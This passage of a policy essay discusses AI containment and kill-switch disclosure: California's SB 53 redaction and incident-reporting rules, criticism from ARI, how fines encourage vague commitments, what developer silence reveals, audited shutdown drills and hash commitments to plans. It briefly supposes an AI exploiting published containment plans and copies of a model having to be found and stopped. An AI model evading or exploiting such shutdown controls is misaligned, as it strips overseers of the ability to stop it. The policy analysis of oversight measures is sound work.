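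The law lets developers redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. ZwillGen, a law firm, expects companies' legal teams to decide which parts of their internal protocols and test results they can safely withhold. Lawyers are likely to be cautious because of liability as well as security, and readers can't easily tell which reason explains a given redaction.

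Reports about actual incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers normally have 15 days to submit them, and 24 hours in the most urgent cases. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that public records laws do not apply to these reports, and that the office will publish only an annual summary that names no companies. This is close to what the third premise calls for, since officials get the details and the public does not. However, another developer with the same weakness might wait a year for a summary too general to act on.

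*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could publish a framework that does almost nothing about a risk it considers unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing an updated version, though the law requires it to explain a significant change within 30 days. ARI prefers New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required reasonable safeguards as well as a redacted copy of the safety protocol.

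The penalties make the problem slightly worse. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. A promise of an "appropriate and timely response" is much harder to break than a commitment to stop a model within 30 minutes, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague, even about things an AI could not exploit.

### What outsiders can learn from silence

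In September 2026, President Trump said of robots that people would "always have something to stop them" and spoke of "a little gear". Axios took the remark as a hint at kill-switch technology. Trump didn't identify any measure, say who would control it, or explain how it would work against an AI without a robot body. He could have made the remark whether or not he had a secret plan.

Silence is similarly uninformative. Suppose half of all developers have a good containment plan, 80% of those say nothing about it for the reasons above, and every developer without a plan is silent too. An outsider should then put the chance that a silent developer has a good plan at 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9), only slightly below the initial 50%. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight, hedged when he told Fortune (2026) that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing", because someone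 who relies on public information can't be more definite.

Disclosure rules would make silence more informative. If every developer with a plan had to announce that it had one, and only 5% failed to, the chance that a silent developer had a good plan would fall to about 5%. An AI would learn almost nothing it could use from the announcement.

Companies could still lie, or truthfully say they have a plan when the plan is bad. An independent auditor could partly address this by reading the plan, watching staff carry it out in an exercise, and publishing the date and result without the details. The auditor might report that staff found and stopped every running copy of a test model in 40 minutes. Readers would learn more about the company's readiness from that report than from a long published plan that nobody had tried to follow.

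The company can also prove mathematically that a plan existed on a certain date. It adds a long random number to the text and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. It then publishes the string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the plan, and changing even one word would produce a different string. After an incident, the company could show investigators the plan and the random number, and they could repeat the calculation to confirm that the plan had not changed since the company published the string. They would still have to read the plan to judge its quality.
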